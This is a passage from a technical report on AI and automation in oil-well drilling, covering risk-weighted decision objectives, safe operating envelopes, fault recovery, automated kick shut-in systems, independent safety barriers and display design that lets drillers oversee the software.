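Small differences in friction changed the system's choices. Two cases had slightly different starting values, and the system recommended reciprocating in one and drilling on in the other. Another two had the same average frictions, but one was more uncertain, as happens when nobody has run a friction test for a while. In that case, the system recommended a test. It needed no special rule for this. A wider range of possible frictions includes more bad ones, which raise the expected cost, and a test lowers that cost by bringing the estimate closer to the real value.

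This is how a careful driller might behave, but the evidence is narrow. The examples show individual choices and do not compare the system's total time or number of incidents with a human driller's. The well was also undemanding, since removing cuttings was not a particular problem and extra annular friction barely changed the pump pressure. The risk model covered six kinds of damage in the hole, but four (a blocked annulus, fractured rock, lost mud and loss of well control) depended on that pressure and played no significant part.

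Errors in real sensors would also make the task harder. Cayeux and colleagues suggest adding measurement error to the uncertainty calculation. Random noise would widen the range of possible frictions and make the system more cautious, but a torque sensor that always reads low could make it overconfident because the wrong readings would be consistent. Such errors are common, according to John de Wardt, who cited a 2014 study of six rigs in which about 24% of the drilling data, including torque readings, were inaccurate (Whitfield, 2026, *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel*). He remains sceptical that the industry has fixed the problem.

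### Where the score departs from operator intent

Time is a poor measure of some kinds of harm. If an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a blowout that would stop work for 2,000 hours, that risk adds 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, to the expected time. The system would therefore take the action to save two minutes. No sensible operating company would want this, because a blowout can also kill people and pollute the sea.

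Cayeux and colleagues include loss of well control, such as a kick, among the incidents their system measures in hours of lost time, although the system cannot carry out well control operations. They do not rely on this estimate alone. A safe operating envelope also limits the commands to the machines, whatever the score. If the company would not accept a certain harm to save any amount of time, it should set a limit against that harm instead of converting it to hours.

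An average can also hide a risk that matters to the company. With the correct probabilities, plans A and B score almost the same, but A is five times as likely to take 100 hours or more. If the rig has to leave for another well in three days, the company may care more about that risk than about a 0.8-hour difference in expected time.

The system omits other aims altogether. It does not consider well placement, so reaching the best part of the reservoir does not improve the score, and the 2021 version did not detect or reduce drill string vibration. The calculation also ends at section depth, so the score does not include the delay if a rough hole makes it difficult to run casing the next day. To account for this delay, an engineer has to add a cost for hole quality or extend the calculation to include the casing job.

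### Scoring with money and weights

A system that measures its decisions in money can account for more of these aims than one that measures them in hours. In 2019, Chmela, Barrett and colleagues described a commercial steering system that chooses between rotating the drill string, which drills faster, and sliding it forward without rotation to turn the well. The system estimates what each decision will cost the operating company, including rig time, the risks of a crooked well and the possible loss of oil and gas production. It had steered more than 800 wells within guidelines set by the operating companies.

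Someone still has to put a price on a crooked well and forecast the lost production. Chmela and colleagues published a comparison of eight wells in Texas, but it measured drilling time and the amount and quality of sliding, so its results cannot confirm that the software priced future production correctly.

Many systems combine aims by giving each one a weight. Djecta, Alyaev and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty*, use this approach for well placement, one of the aims that Cayeux and colleagues left out:

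reward = contact weight × contact score − exit weight × distance outside the target layer

The contact score is highest in the middle of the layer. The reward doesn't include sharp bends because a fixed limit rules them out. Djecta and colleagues tested three decision methods with the same reward in an industrial simulator, and also measured how smoothly each one steered. They caution that a negative reward represents a departure from the desired path, not a financial loss. A company's geologists and engineers therefore have to set these weights by deciding how much time near the edge of the layer is as bad as a brief exit from it, which they can't work out from the price of oil alone.

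Adding another goal doesn't always make drilling more cautious. *Research on the Multi-Objective Optimization of Drilling Parameters* (2026) notes that most studies maximize drilling speed alone, whereas it weights speed and mechanical specific energy equally. Using a model and records from 12 deep wells in China, the researchers calculated that better settings would have raised speed by 13.1% and cut specific energy by 23.5% in one well, but no rig had drilled with those settings.

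The two goals mostly pointed in the same direction, with only local conflicts, partly because the standard formula for specific energy divides the work of rotation by the drilling speed. At the same weight on bit, torque and rotation speed, a bit that drills faster gets a better energy score. For the same reason, the 20% weight for specific energy in the default score of the Nabors and Corva software partly rewards speed again, rather than serving as a 20% weight on safety.

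Even when goals have equal weights, their influence on a decision depends on how engineers scale them. If the speed scale runs from 10 to 20 metres an hour, a gain of one metre an hour is a tenth of the scale. If it runs from 0 to 50, the same gain is a fiftieth. Changing the scale can therefore reverse a decision while the weights on the screen remain 50:50.

### Systems that learn

Some newer systems learn how the well responds to their settings, or learn the policy for choosing them. The drilling contractor Helmerich & Payne (H&P) tested software that predicts drilling speed from past and live data and uses a physics model to rule out rotation speeds likely to cause strong vibration. The software ran 97% of the drilling on a 7,000-foot horizontal section in South Texas, according to Whitfield (2026), in *H&P set to launch ROP optimizer combining machine learning with physics-based modeling*.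 Average drilling speed was 26% higher than on two neighbouring wells.

That result is promising for speed, though two wells are a small comparison. The operating company cannot tell from the published figures whether the hole was smoother or easier to line with casing. Learning improved the predictions of drilling speed, but people still chose speed as the goal.

Reinforcement learning, in which software finds a policy by trial and error, requires many attempts. Cayeux and colleagues warn that learning only from the current well would be dangerous and provide too little data, so researchers train the software on simulations or past records. *Deep reinforcement learning for automated decision making*, published in October 2025, applies the method to cleaning and conditioning the hole. The software chose when to circulate mud and when to ream or wash the hole, and the researchers compared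 its choices with those of real crews. They judged the software better in three examples involving hole cleaning, operating time and the stability of the hole. But past records show only how the well responded to the crew's choices, so the benefit of the software's alternatives remains an estimate.

Learning of this kind is at an early stage on working land rigs. Drilling Contractor (2026) describes a project by the contractor Patterson-UTI as the first reported field development of a reinforcement learning network on land drilling rigs. The network schedules the rig's generators and does not choose how to drill the well.

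### Who sets the balance between speed and risk

Engineers could make the objective more or less cautious by adding a single number:

score = time for the actions + caution factor × expected time lost to incidents

A factor of 1 gives Cayeux and colleagues' objective. With a factor of 3, if the system underestimates plan A's risk as 5%, plan A scores 49 hours and plan B scores 47.6, so the system chooses B despite the error. The same factor would also slow the rig where the estimates were right, and slower drilling leaves the rock exposed for longer. Choosing the factor means deciding how much time the operating company will give up to protect itself against mistakes in the model.

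In practice, different people make this choice. Ryan Carroll of SLB told the industry panel in August 2026 that the company's staff now talk more about how the software should behave, including whether it should be aggressive or conservative. Drilling Contractor (2020) describes an arrangement in which the driller is mainly responsible for setting limits for the optimizer and for the automatic driller that carries out its choices. In H&P's test, the contractor and the operating company agreed on the limits and on how often the settings would change. The driller approved the software's use and could take over at any time, but new settings then took effect without further approval.

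In the master's thesis *Rig Brain*, Alshuwayer (2025) argues that the operating company should own the software layer that connects the decision logic, the safety checks and the suppliers' programs. This would give the company more control over how the system represents the company's intent. But ownership would not guarantee that the company's staff understood the model, and the contractor would still need a say because its crew faces much of the danger.

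In a workable arrangement, the operating company would approve the list of incidents, their costs and the caution factor, and the contractor would have to agree to any change that could put the crew at greater risk. The supplier could propose and explain changes but not make them alone. The driller should be free to choose a more cautious setting immediately, but should need approval to exceed the agreed level of risk. A written record of the reasons for each setting would help the next crew follow the company's priorities.

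Changes to drilling limits need the same approval as changes to the weights. SLB's *Redefining drilling performance* (2025) describes traditional drilling plans as "intentionally conservative" and promotes software that recalculates the boundaries and works closer to the technical limits. SLB reports that one customer cut drilling time from 40 days to about 25. Some of the unused margin may be waste, but some may reflect the company's distrust of its data. Software that removes this margin changes how much risk the company takes, even if the weights stay the same.

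Before approving a change, engineers could run the old and new settings on the same past wells and look at every decision that differs. This would expose a change that saves two hours on average by skipping half the friction tests. Cayeux and colleagues suggest including the autonomous system in the simulations that engineers use to plan a well, so that the plan accounts for how the system will drill. The operating company could use those simulations to challenge the incident costs before the rig starts work.

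The driller also needs to know what an approval covers. The system by Cayeux and colleagues can display the most probable sequence of actions to the end of the section, but the researchers note that this exact sequence is unlikely to happen. If something unexpected occurs, the policy may call for different actions. A driller who approves the displayed plan therefore also accepts actions that are not on the screen, so the display should include the response to at least a few plausible surprises.

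Software that keeps learning complicates approval further. In H&P's test on a virtual rig, the software updated its prediction model after every 100 feet of drilling, so its choices could change while the goal and limits stayed the same. People cannot reasonably review every update during a long section, but the operating company can approve the update method, require tests on data from past wells, and keep the last approved version ready in case a new one makes worse choices.

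## Setting limits and safeguards that work without the AI

Even with a well-chosen objective, software can issue a dangerous command if its estimate of conditions in the well is wrong. Cayeux and colleagues therefore put protective functions between the decision software and the well. Every command to the machines is capped by a safe operating envelope, a set of limits that is continuously recalculated. If trouble develops anyway, fault detection triggers a prepared response. Their system does not include the last layer, which is independent shutdown and well control equipment.

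### The safe operating envelope

Faster pumping creates more friction in the annulus and so more pressure on the rock. In simplified form, the maximum flow is the highest rate at which:

pressure of the mud column + friction from pumping + pressure from pipe movement < fracture pressure

The limit keeps changing because friction depends on depth, temperature, the amount of cuttings in the mud, and the movement and rotation of the string. On a floating rig, waves also heave the string up and down. If the limit is 2,100 litres a minute and either the driller or the software requests 2,400, the pumps receive a command for 2,100.

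The envelope also limits how quickly the pumps can speed up or slow down, because rapid acceleration can fracture the rock and rapid deceleration can let formation fluid into the well. After a connection, the system calculates a minimum wait between the first flow and the next increase, so that the gelled mud can start moving without a surge. Gentle acceleration also makes it easier to detect a pack-off, in which cuttings block the annulus, because a pressure spike from the pumps can look like one.

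Pipe speed needs limits in both directions because the string acts like a loose piston. Pulling it up lowers the pressure below (swabbing) and may draw fluid into the well. Lowering it raises the pressure (surging) and may fracture the rock. The speed limit depends on how long the mud has been gelling when the pumps are off, and on the flow rate and rotation speed when they are on.

Chmela, Gibson and colleagues, in *Adaptive automation facilitates efficient, safe tripping operations*, compare these limits to anti-lock brakes, because the driller keeps full control until a command would put the well at risk. They work for Sekal, which sells such a system, and recommend introducing it in stages. The software at first only monitors the well, then displays limits and sounds alarms, and finally enforces the limits. On one North Sea well, the crew was lowering a joint of casing every 25 seconds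 when the model showed pressure approaching the fracture limit. After a warning, the crew slowed to 35 seconds a joint, without automatic control.

Their other example compares the pressure during tripping with and without the limits. The pressure stays inside the window when the limits are on, whereas without them it falls below the pore pressure and fluid enters the well. But both pressure curves come from the same kind of model that sets the limits, so the comparison cannot reveal errors in the model.

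The system by Cayeux and colleagues also uses limits when it looks for faster drilling settings. It rejects combinations that would buckle the string, leave cuttings behind or push the pressure outside the window. It normally changes one setting at a time, by a small step. If it finds no valid option, it may change several settings at once and then try larger steps. An operating company might prefer the software to consult the driller at that point, since it may be a sign of trouble that no small change is safe.

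### Detecting a fault and recovering from it

Even when a command is within the limits, the drill string can still hit an unknown obstruction. The system therefore calculates an expected range for each of hook load, torque and pump pressure, and responds when a measurement falls outside its range.

| Fault | First response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Overpull (string catches on the way up) or excessive set-down weight (string rests on an obstruction on the way down) | Move the string the opposite way until the bit starts to move | Reciprocate the string |
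| Over-torque | Stop rotation, let the string unwind and lift the bit off the bottom | Move the string up and down without rotation, restart rotation in steps, then reciprocate |
| Overpressure | Cut the pump rate to a preset value, lift the bit and observe the pressure; then stop the pumps or choose a rate the well can take | Reciprocate to wear away the blockage |

The first response limits the damage, and the recovery tries to restore normal drilling. After an overpull, for example, the system has to allow for stretch, because the top of a long drill string may move some distance before the bit does. If the hook load remains erratic while the string moves up and down, the system stops the recovery and enters a safe mode, which gives the driller time to take over.

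Overpressure is the hardest of these faults to identify. A gauge in the annulus would show it best, but its readings usually travel to the surface too slowly through the mud. The system therefore relies on the standpipe pressure, measured at the surface where the mud enters the string. This pressure also rises when something blocks the inside of the string, which does not threaten the rock, so the system may cut the pumps unnecessarily.

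The rig's own control system carries out these responses without waiting for a command from the decision software. However, it receives the expected values from separate calculations. If the connection fails, the last values may soon be out of date, so engineers need to decide how long the rig may keep using them.

### What makes a barrier independent

The Norwegian regulator Havtil commissioned the certification company DNV to examine the risks of AI in the petroleum industry. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) use a bowtie model, a diagram with an unsafe condition at its centre. The left side shows possible causes, such as poor data, inadequate training of the AI or a hardware failure, and barriers that might prevent the condition. The right side shows the accidents that could follow and the barriers that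 stop the condition from leading to them. On a well, the unsafe condition might be a pump command that is pushing the pressure toward the fracture limit.

The barriers on the right include a manual override, a separate control function that can keep the process safe, and a safety function that shuts it down. Markussen and colleagues point out that an override running on the same hardware as the AI is not independent, whatever caused the problem. If that computer freezes, a stop button on its screen may freeze too.

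A separate stop button only helps if someone knows when to press it. An AI program can produce an ordinary-looking set-point for a situation absent from its training, and that output may not trigger an alarm. All three barriers therefore need a way to detect the unsafe condition fast enough without depending on the AI system. Keeping people away from dangerous machinery, by contrast, protects them even if nobody detects the fault. Exxon's robotic pipe handling gives some of this protection.

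Markussen and colleagues argue that when a person has to detect the problem from raw measurements, knowledge of the process is usually far more valuable than knowledge of the algorithm. A driller who sees mud still flowing from the well after the pumps have stopped has reason to suspect a kick, even without knowing how the software chose its last pump rate. But even an expert may miss a small deviation. This matters most when the company drills close to the pressure limits, where a small deviation may be enough to cause harm.

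The safety standards used in Norway give human intervention only limited credit. They apply a safety integrity level (SIL), a formal rating of how dependable a safety function is. A company must assume that a control function without such a rating will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If a person has to activate the barrier, the standards recommend counting it as reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most:

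one fault in 10 years ÷ 10 = one unprotected fault in 100 years, at best

A company with 100 such rigs would have to plan for about one unprotected fault a year. These figures are assumptions for risk analysis, not failure rates measured on rigs, but they explain why DNV does not accept a watchful driller as enough protection against a disaster.

Shutting everything down is not always safe either. Markussen and colleagues give the example of the system that holds a floating rig in position, which needs an independent backup because stopping it would be dangerous. Stopping the pumps also removes friction pressure that may be helping to hold back formation fluid. A well with a narrow pressure window may therefore need a second way to maintain pressure as well as a stop button.

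### One faulty pressure gauge

The safe operating envelope meets only part of DNV's standard. It can block a bad command from the AI, but it relies on models and sensors that may mislead both the AI and the driller. For example, the envelope, the AI and the driller can all depend on the standpipe gauge.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the weakest rock fractures at 400 bar. The still mud exerts 380 bar there, and pumping adds 15 bar of friction, for a total of 395. The gauge then slowly drifts and reads too low. If the system adjusts its model to fit this gauge, it may attribute the falling pressure to a wider or cleaner hole and reduce its estimate of friction from 15 bar to 10. It would then calculate that the pumps could run faster, until friction reached 20 bar. The real friction at that rate would be 30 bar:

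380 + 30 = 410 bar

The envelope would allow a command that fractures the rock.

Fault detection might not catch the error, because it compares the gauge with a prediction from the same adjusted model. A sudden blockage would still show up as a jump in pressure. But if cuttings built up slowly, the drift could cancel out the rise in pressure, and the reading would look normal.

The same gauge could cause harm during well control. After closing in a kick, the crew pumps it out while adjusting the choke, a valve on the returning mud. *Demonstration of Automated Pressure Control System for Assisted Well Control Offshore Norway* describes a method, approved by DNV, that adjusts the choke automatically to hold the standpipe pressure constant. If such a controller relied on one gauge and that gauge's reading drifted down by 5 bar, the controller would close the choke until the reading recovered,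 adding about 5 bar of real pressure throughout the well.

A shutdown system that detects kicks from the flow of returning mud would not share this fault. It would probably miss the fracture, but it could still respond if fluid later entered the well. A system that measures something different therefore adds more protection here than a second computer running the same calculation.

Flow measurements can also mislead. *Human in the Loop* (Kvalo, Duarte and Laird, 2024) describes an incident during managed pressure drilling in which the system accepted readings of up to 3,000 gallons a minute and treated anything higher as bad data. When the well flowed faster than that, the system reported zero flow. The crew concluded that the choke had plugged and was late in raising the pressure to hold back the flow. If the system had shown the reading as invalid, with the last accepted value beside it,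 the crew would have had a better chance of recognising the problem.

Ambrus (2017) notes that control methods for managed pressure drilling usually assume that sensors and machines work perfectly, which is rarely true on a real well. Before relying on a barrier, engineers could feed it a frozen, drifting or missing reading and check whether another measurement reveals the fault.

### Automated well control

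Safe Influx, a company in Aberdeen, sells a system that can shut in a well during drilling without waiting for the driller. Atchison (2024), in *Automated Well Control Value Proposition*, and Atchison and Dunphy (2024), in *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control*, describe how it works. Atchison is the company's managing director, and Dunphy works for Finesse, which built the controller. The sequence is:

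1. **Detection.** The system monitors the rig's existing sensors for a pre-agreed sign of a kick, typically a gain of five barrels or a 10% increase in flow.
2. **Space-out.** It moves the string so that the preventer will close around plain pipe instead of one of the thick joints between pipes.
3. **Stopping the machines.** It stops rotation and then the mud pumps.
4. **Closing the preventer.** It closes the device chosen beforehand. Steel rams take about 30 seconds to close, and an annular preventer, which squeezes a rubber ring around the pipe, takes about 45.

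The sequence runs unless the driller interrupts it with an emergency stop or switches the system off, so the driller has to know that it has started. Kvalo and colleagues warn that if automation responds to a kick without telling the driller, the driller may act on a false idea of what the machines are doing. They recommend that the system send a message whenever it changes state and that, on some unfamiliar wells, a person confirm the change first.

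The system's controller is separate from the drilling optimizer, but it gets its measurements from the rig and sends commands through the rig's control systems. The controller has two processors that check each other and is of a type certified for safety work, but the complete chain has no SIL certificate because the rig equipment it needed was not available in certified form. The processors also cannot correct a flow reading that is wrong before it reaches them.

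The system has gone through several trials:

- According to ISHN's *New oilfield safety product to undergo field trials*, dozens of simulator tests compared shut-ins with and without it.
- The first field trial used a 40-year-old test rig in Aberdeen, JPT reported.
- Later, Safe Influx and NOV connected the controller to simulators of a rig and a well, and then to a test rig in Texas. There the team used a second pump to imitate a kick. The system moved the string to the right position, stopped the machines and closed the annular preventer.

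About 40 people from roughly 12 companies saw the Texas system in a later demonstration. Atchison and Dunphy report that the system met every test objective, with no injuries or damage. The trials show that the sequence can operate real equipment, but they used a pump to imitate a kick. That is much easier to detect than gas entering a working well, where mud losses, waves and changing pump rates can make the readings harder to interpret.

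*Automated Well Control Improves Reliability and Reduces Risk in Well Construction* (Atchison and Bhatti, 2023) reports a 94% reduction in exposure to human factors. This figure comes from comparing the manual and automated tasks, not from accident counts. It does not mean 94% fewer blowouts, because a sensor or valve can still fail and someone can still enter the wrong trigger.

### Faster shut-ins and false alarms

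A faster shut-in lets less fluid into the well, which makes the kick easier to remove:

kick volume = volume at detection + inflow rate × time until the preventer closes

Suppose fluid enters the well at two barrels a minute. A driller who recognises the kick after 12 barrels and closes the well four minutes later lets in 20 barrels. An automated system that triggers at five barrels and closes the well in two minutes lets in nine. Juliana Bond, writing for Engineer Live, gives a bigger benefit for Safe Influx, with kicks typically 20–25% the size of those in manual shut-ins. The benefit depends greatly on how quickly the drillers in the comparison reacted, so a company should test the system against its own crews.

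Acting quickly also leaves less time to check whether the kick is real. Safe Influx's logic includes three flow checks and several delays, and it takes no further action if a check fails to confirm the kick. In the example above, each extra 30 seconds of checking would add one barrel to a real kick.

False alarms have been a persistent problem in kick detection. According to SPE, Shell, National Oilwell Varco (now NOV) and Noble Drilling began a project partly because many existing systems gave frequent false alarms and worked only in certain conditions. Shell considered better reliability a step toward responding to kicks automatically. More recently, Oil & Gas Journal's *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* noted that one method of estimating how gas moves through a well has high false-alarm rates when the data are noisy.

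Because kicks are rare, even an apparently good detector may produce mostly false shut-ins. Atchison's cost model assumes 0.6 kicks per well and a cost of $500,000 a day. On a 60-day well, a detector that gave one false shut-in a week would produce about nine false shut-ins for every 0.6 real ones. At three hours each, the false ones would cost about $560,000. Atchison's listed inputs include blowouts, spills and recovery from kicks, but not false shut-ins. A shut-in can also make the drill string more likely to get stuck, because the string stops moving. And if the system keeps closing the well for no reason, drillers may switch it off.

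Still, a blowout can kill people, so some false shut-ins are worth accepting. A company could first run the detector on several wells without letting it close the preventer. The company would get a reasonable count of false alarms but see few real kicks, so it would also need to simulate kicks to find out how many the detector misses.

Rigs can also avoid a full automatic shut-in for every suspected kick. JPT's *Automation Reduces Human Error in Influx Detection and Well Control* describes a system that helps detect a kick, positions the string and prepares for the shut-in. If the driller makes the final decision, a false alarm causes less disruption, but a distracted driller can still delay the closure. Oilfield Technology's *Rig trial of integration of MPD and automated well control technology completed* describes a managed pressure system that removes small kicks itself and activates Safe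 Influx only when conditions exceed its limits. This should reduce unnecessary shut-ins, although both systems may fail together if they share a faulty sensor.

### Where AI is used in safety functions

Safe Influx automates well control with fixed rules, choosing from actions that engineers defined beforehand. The envelope and fault responses that Cayeux and colleagues describe rely mainly on physical models and prepared procedures. Both can therefore protect the well automatically without a learning system deciding when to act.

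Markussen and colleagues did not expect AI to be used in dedicated safety functions in the near future, and Havtil's *AI on the fast track* repeats that assessment. Safety functions in the petroleum industry have fairly simple logic, so the extra complexity of AI is hard to justify. Suppliers would also have to meet strict requirements for developing and testing the software. AI is more likely to be used to control drilling and advise the crew.

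Researchers from Petrobras and Fluminense Federal University built a prototype neural network to detect kicks, using data from deepwater wells in Brazil between 2018 and mid-2025. The network supports the crew's decisions but does not close the well. According to JPT, it reduced the historical rate of false kicks by 31% and detected kicks an average of 100 minutes before the corresponding operational reports. Crews may report a kick some time after recognising it, so the network's lead over the driller may be shorter.

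Markussen and colleagues suggest that AI might later activate a safety function in addition to human activation. In the safest version, the AI could request or start a shut-in but never block one started by the driller or a fixed trigger. If the AI missed a kick, the existing protection would still be in place, although false shut-ins would remain a problem. An earlier evaluation for BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, similarly said that automated well control and early kick detection should supplement standard well control rather than replace it.

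The boundary is less clear for control software. On a well with a narrow pressure window, software that continuously adjusts the pumps and choke may be what keeps formation fluid out of the well, even if the company classifies it as a control function. Suppliers have much more freedom in how they develop and test such software, so they can add AI with less proof that it is safe. Before allowing this, the operating company needs to work out what would keep the pressure within the window if the software failed, and which measurements would reveal the failure.

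## Showing the driller what the system is doing

A measurement that reveals a failure helps only if someone sees it in time and understands it. When Havtil audited the Norwegian oil company Vår Energi, it heard that the company expected crews to monitor automated drilling systems and step in when necessary. Havtil noted, based on earlier audits, that crews can do this safely only if the equipment and the organisation make it possible.

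### What each person needs to know

*A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*, by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at NORCE, examines how people can supervise such systems. According to Havtil, the information a person needs depends on their role. People who run the operation need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain its estimates are, while supervisors need to understand the system's limitations. Too much information would make the situation harder to understand.

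On an automated well, the needs might divide as follows:

| Person | Main question | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Driller | Does anyone need to act now? | Which system has control; its current and next action; uncertainty; distance to the limits |
| Remote supervisor | Could one fault affect several systems? | Which programs share a sensor or model; lost connections; known limitations |
| Auditor | Why did this happen? | Commands, reasons and data in order of time; software versions; what the crew's screens showed |

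The driller can use the distance to a limit more easily as a time:

time left = distance to the limit ÷ speed of approach

If the pressure is 12 bar below the fracture limit and rising by 2 bar a minute, the driller has six minutes to act. If the pressure estimate could be 4 bar too low, the driller may have only four minutes.

A remote supervisor may be watching several rigs. Shashi Talya of Halliburton warned in JPT's *Societies Tackle Human Challenges of Automation* that copying the driller's displays into a remote centre would overload the person there. A supervisor could instead start with a list of rigs that need attention, then open a diagram of how one rig's programs depend on each other. If a flow meter freezes, the diagram should show every program that uses its readings.

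The auditor has more time than the driller but wasn't there. A log of commands and sensor readings can make a missed warning look obvious afterwards, even if the warning was on a page the driller had no reason to open. The record therefore needs to include what was on the driller's screen.

### What the system is doing and why

Transparency means that people can see what a system is doing now, while explainability means that they can find out why it works as it does. A screen that shows weight on bit falling from 12 tonnes to 10 is transparent. It also explains the change if it shows that the software reduces weight whenever shocks at the bit pass a set level.

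Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles on human oversight and found that the two terms overlap. They regard oversight as a further step, because a person also needs the authority and ability to intervene. One of the articles lists questions that users should be able to ask:

- Why did the system choose one action over another?
- When does it succeed or fail?
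- When can people trust it?
- How can they correct its errors?

Only the first question is always about the decision on the screen. Engineers can answer much of the rest before drilling starts, which leaves more room on the screen for what is happening in the well. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist for the US Air Force, told JPT that automation should also show what it can do now and what it will be able to do in the near future. A driller who knows the software will raise the pump rate in two minutes can object before it does.

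Drillers may misjudge software that is working correctly. *Deploying cloud-based drilling automation* (Fox, 2026) gives an example from Predictive Drilling, made by Fox's employer, Corva. The software reduces weight on bit (WOB) because of vibration, as the operating company's procedure requires. The driller sees that more weight is available and assumes that the software is performing badly. Several operating companies now require a reason code with every automated action, such as "Reducing WOB due to elevated shock levels".

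Fox says this transparency builds trust and leads more crews to use the software, but gives no evidence that it helps drillers catch bad decisions. The codes could even make bad decisions harder to catch. If the shock sensor is faulty, the code will still show a sensible reason for a mistaken action, and a driller who trusts the codes may not look further. Showing the sensor reading and its age beside the code would give the driller something to check.

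The driller also needs to know whether the rig carried out a command. In the arrangement Fox describes, the rig's control system rejects any remote set-point outside the limits the driller has entered. Suppose the software requests 120 revolutions a minute, the limit is 110, and the string is turning at 100. If the screen shows only "100", the driller may think the software chose that speed. The screen should show the request, the rejection and the measured speed.

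The age of the data matters because remote software works with a delay. Fox reports strong results when a round trip between the rig and the remote software takes five to seven seconds. At about 15 seconds, the software may respond too late when a joint in the drill string catches on something, and at 60 seconds most automatic control becomes impractical. A driller who can see the delay growing has a reason to take over before it becomes too long.

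### Fitting it on the screen

Every new supplier can bring another screen into an already crowded cabin. Whiteside (2023), in *Driller engagement, feedback essential in human-centered approach to automation design*, reports that Nabors hired consultants to live at a rig and shadow its drillers. The consultants recommended fewer screens, with the most important items first and colours that matched the type of alarm. Nabors also replaced some technical function names with words that drillers use. Ann Jorid Haugland of the equipment maker HMH told Whiteside that a screen should show only what the current process requires. She had seen well-designed displays become cluttered over ten years, so someone has to be responsible for removing items as well as adding them.

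Letting people arrange their own screens can make it harder for them to agree on what is happening in the well. Kvalo and colleagues show three charts of flow into and out of a well, with different colours and orientations. It is hard to tell at a glance that one shows mud being lost and the other two show a gain. The driller and the specialist who controls the well pressure may be looking at such charts while discussing a possible kick. Individual layouts are harmless for many displays, but everyone on the well should see flow, mud volume and pressure in the same colours and on the same scales.

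Kvalo and colleagues also point out that when a gauge shows no history, people have to watch it continuously to notice a trend. With a short chart of recent readings beside the number, they don't have to. The chart should include the expected value, because a rise in torque may be normal as the hole gets deeper.

### Autonomous drilling on uncertain data

In one scenario by Mihai and colleagues, an autonomous system makes decisions from uncertain data, and the driller has too little insight into those decisions to intervene in time. The following example, with invented times and figures, shows how this could happen.

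At 06:00 the crew measures the thickness of the mud, and the software uses this figure to calculate how well the mud is lifting cuttings. At 13:00 the crew thins the mud, but nobody enters a new measurement. In this hole the thinner mud lifts cuttings less well, and they begin to collect around the drill string. The software still calculates that the hole is clean, so it keeps drilling at full speed. By 14:00 the torque is 8% above the prediction, too small a difference to trigger fault detection. At 15:00 the crew lifts the string to add a pipe, and it sticks.

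The driller's screen showed the torque, the drilling speed and a green light, but not the age of the mud measurement or that the torque had been drifting away from the prediction for an hour. A better display would have shown "Risk of stuck pipe 3%, could be 1–15%. Mud last measured 7 hours ago." The range should widen as a measurement gets older, just as the system by Cayeux and colleagues raises its uncertainty estimate for friction when nobody has tested the friction for a while.

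The driller had two good chances to intervene. At 13:00, the driller could have had the mud measured again, which would have taken a few minutes. At 14:00, the driller could have stopped drilling and circulated mud to clean the hole, perhaps for half an hour. By 15:00 the pipe was stuck, and the only choice was how to free it. The display therefore had to draw attention to the uncertainty while the well still looked normal. A warning tied only to the torque limit would not have done this.

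Missing and outdated inputs are a problem in practice. IADC's *The One Rig Approach* (2026), the programme of a drilling contractors' forum, describes a system that runs 29 automatic checks a day on data from active US wells. The checks found live data feeds that nobody had connected and incomplete records of the equipment at the bottom of the string. Rob Blue of Juniper, who presented the work, said that programs relying on such data cannot detect when something is missing or out of date. A daily check would be too slow for mud that changed at 13:00, so the driller's screen also needs to show the age of each important input.

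### Managed pressure drilling under supervision

Because the annulus is sealed in managed pressure drilling, closing the choke on the returning mud a little adds back pressure all the way down the well:

pressure at depth = mud column + friction from pumping + back pressure from the choke

When the pumps stop for a connection, the pressure from friction disappears and the choke has to replace it. The method allowed BP to drill wells in the Gulf of Mexico's Na Kika field that it could not drill before, a company representative told JPT.

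In another of Mihai's scenarios, AI runs the choke while a person supervises. The supervisor risks losing situation awareness because the basis for the AI's decisions isn't visible enough.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pressure in the weakest zone is 490 bar during a connection, with 465 from the mud and 25 from the choke. The pumps are off, but 60 litres a minute are still flowing out of the well. The flow could be mud that small cracks in the rock took in during drilling and are now returning as they close, which drillers call ballooning. It could also be caused by formation fluid entering the well because the pore pressure is higher than expected, say 492 bar.

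The AI rates ballooning as more likely. It reduces the back pressure by 5 bar to avoid reopening the cracks. If the cause is really a kick, the reduction makes the kick worse, because the pressure in the well is now 7 bar below the pore pressure instead of 2.

The supervisor sees the back pressure fall from 25 bar to 20 and a message that control is normal. The display doesn't show the AI's interpretation, how uncertain it is, or that the cause could be a kick. A better message would be: "Returning flow probably ballooning (70%), possible kick (30%). Flow should stop within 5 minutes, with less than 200 litres returned." This gives the supervisor a prediction to test. If the well returns 60 litres a minute, the volume passes 200 litres in just over three minutes, and the supervisor can then raise the back pressure or ask the driller to close the well. At the same rate, an alarm set at a gain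 of five barrels, or about 800 litres, would take 13 minutes to sound.

The AI could also ask for approval before it reduces the back pressure. That would be worthwhile here because reducing it helps if the problem has one cause but does harm if it has the other.

The prediction needs to include volume as well as flow rate. Kvalo and colleagues describe a crew who saw the returning flow decreasing and concluded that the well was stable, although 153 barrels had already come back. In another case, a crew shut in the well late because they thought extra flow came from flushing the pipes to the choke, when it was coming from the rock. Both crews settled on one explanation too soon. An AI system that displays only the explanation it rates most likely would encourage the same error in its supervisor.

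Mihai and colleagues have a third scenario, in which a language model makes errors in a drilling plan.

### When suppliers' systems disagree

Two programs with different goals can give conflicting advice. One that limits vibration may recommend slower rotation while another tries to increase drilling speed. Without coordination, "you will have a very confused driller," said Oddbjørn Kvammen of Halliburton (Whitfield, 2025, *North Sea pilot shows potential for interoperability between different automation systems*).

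Programs with the same goal can also classify the rig's activity differently. JPT's *A Big Question for Digital Experts* reports that Schlumberger divided rig activity into 16 states while other companies used 10 to 14. The companies also calculated the states differently, and Schlumberger kept its latest method secret. If one program classifies the activity as drilling and another as reaming, the same torque spike may trigger an alarm in only one of them, because the bit should meet little resistance during reaming. JPT describes a proposal for a common source that would determine the state for all programs. This would remove many contradictions, but a mistake in that source would affect every program.

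Programs may also use similar names for different data. *Requirements for a Drilling and Wells Interoperability Standard*, a draft by the industry group DWIS, would require a description of what each live signal means. A program could then distinguish a measured pump rate from a set-point and account for the signal's uncertainty.

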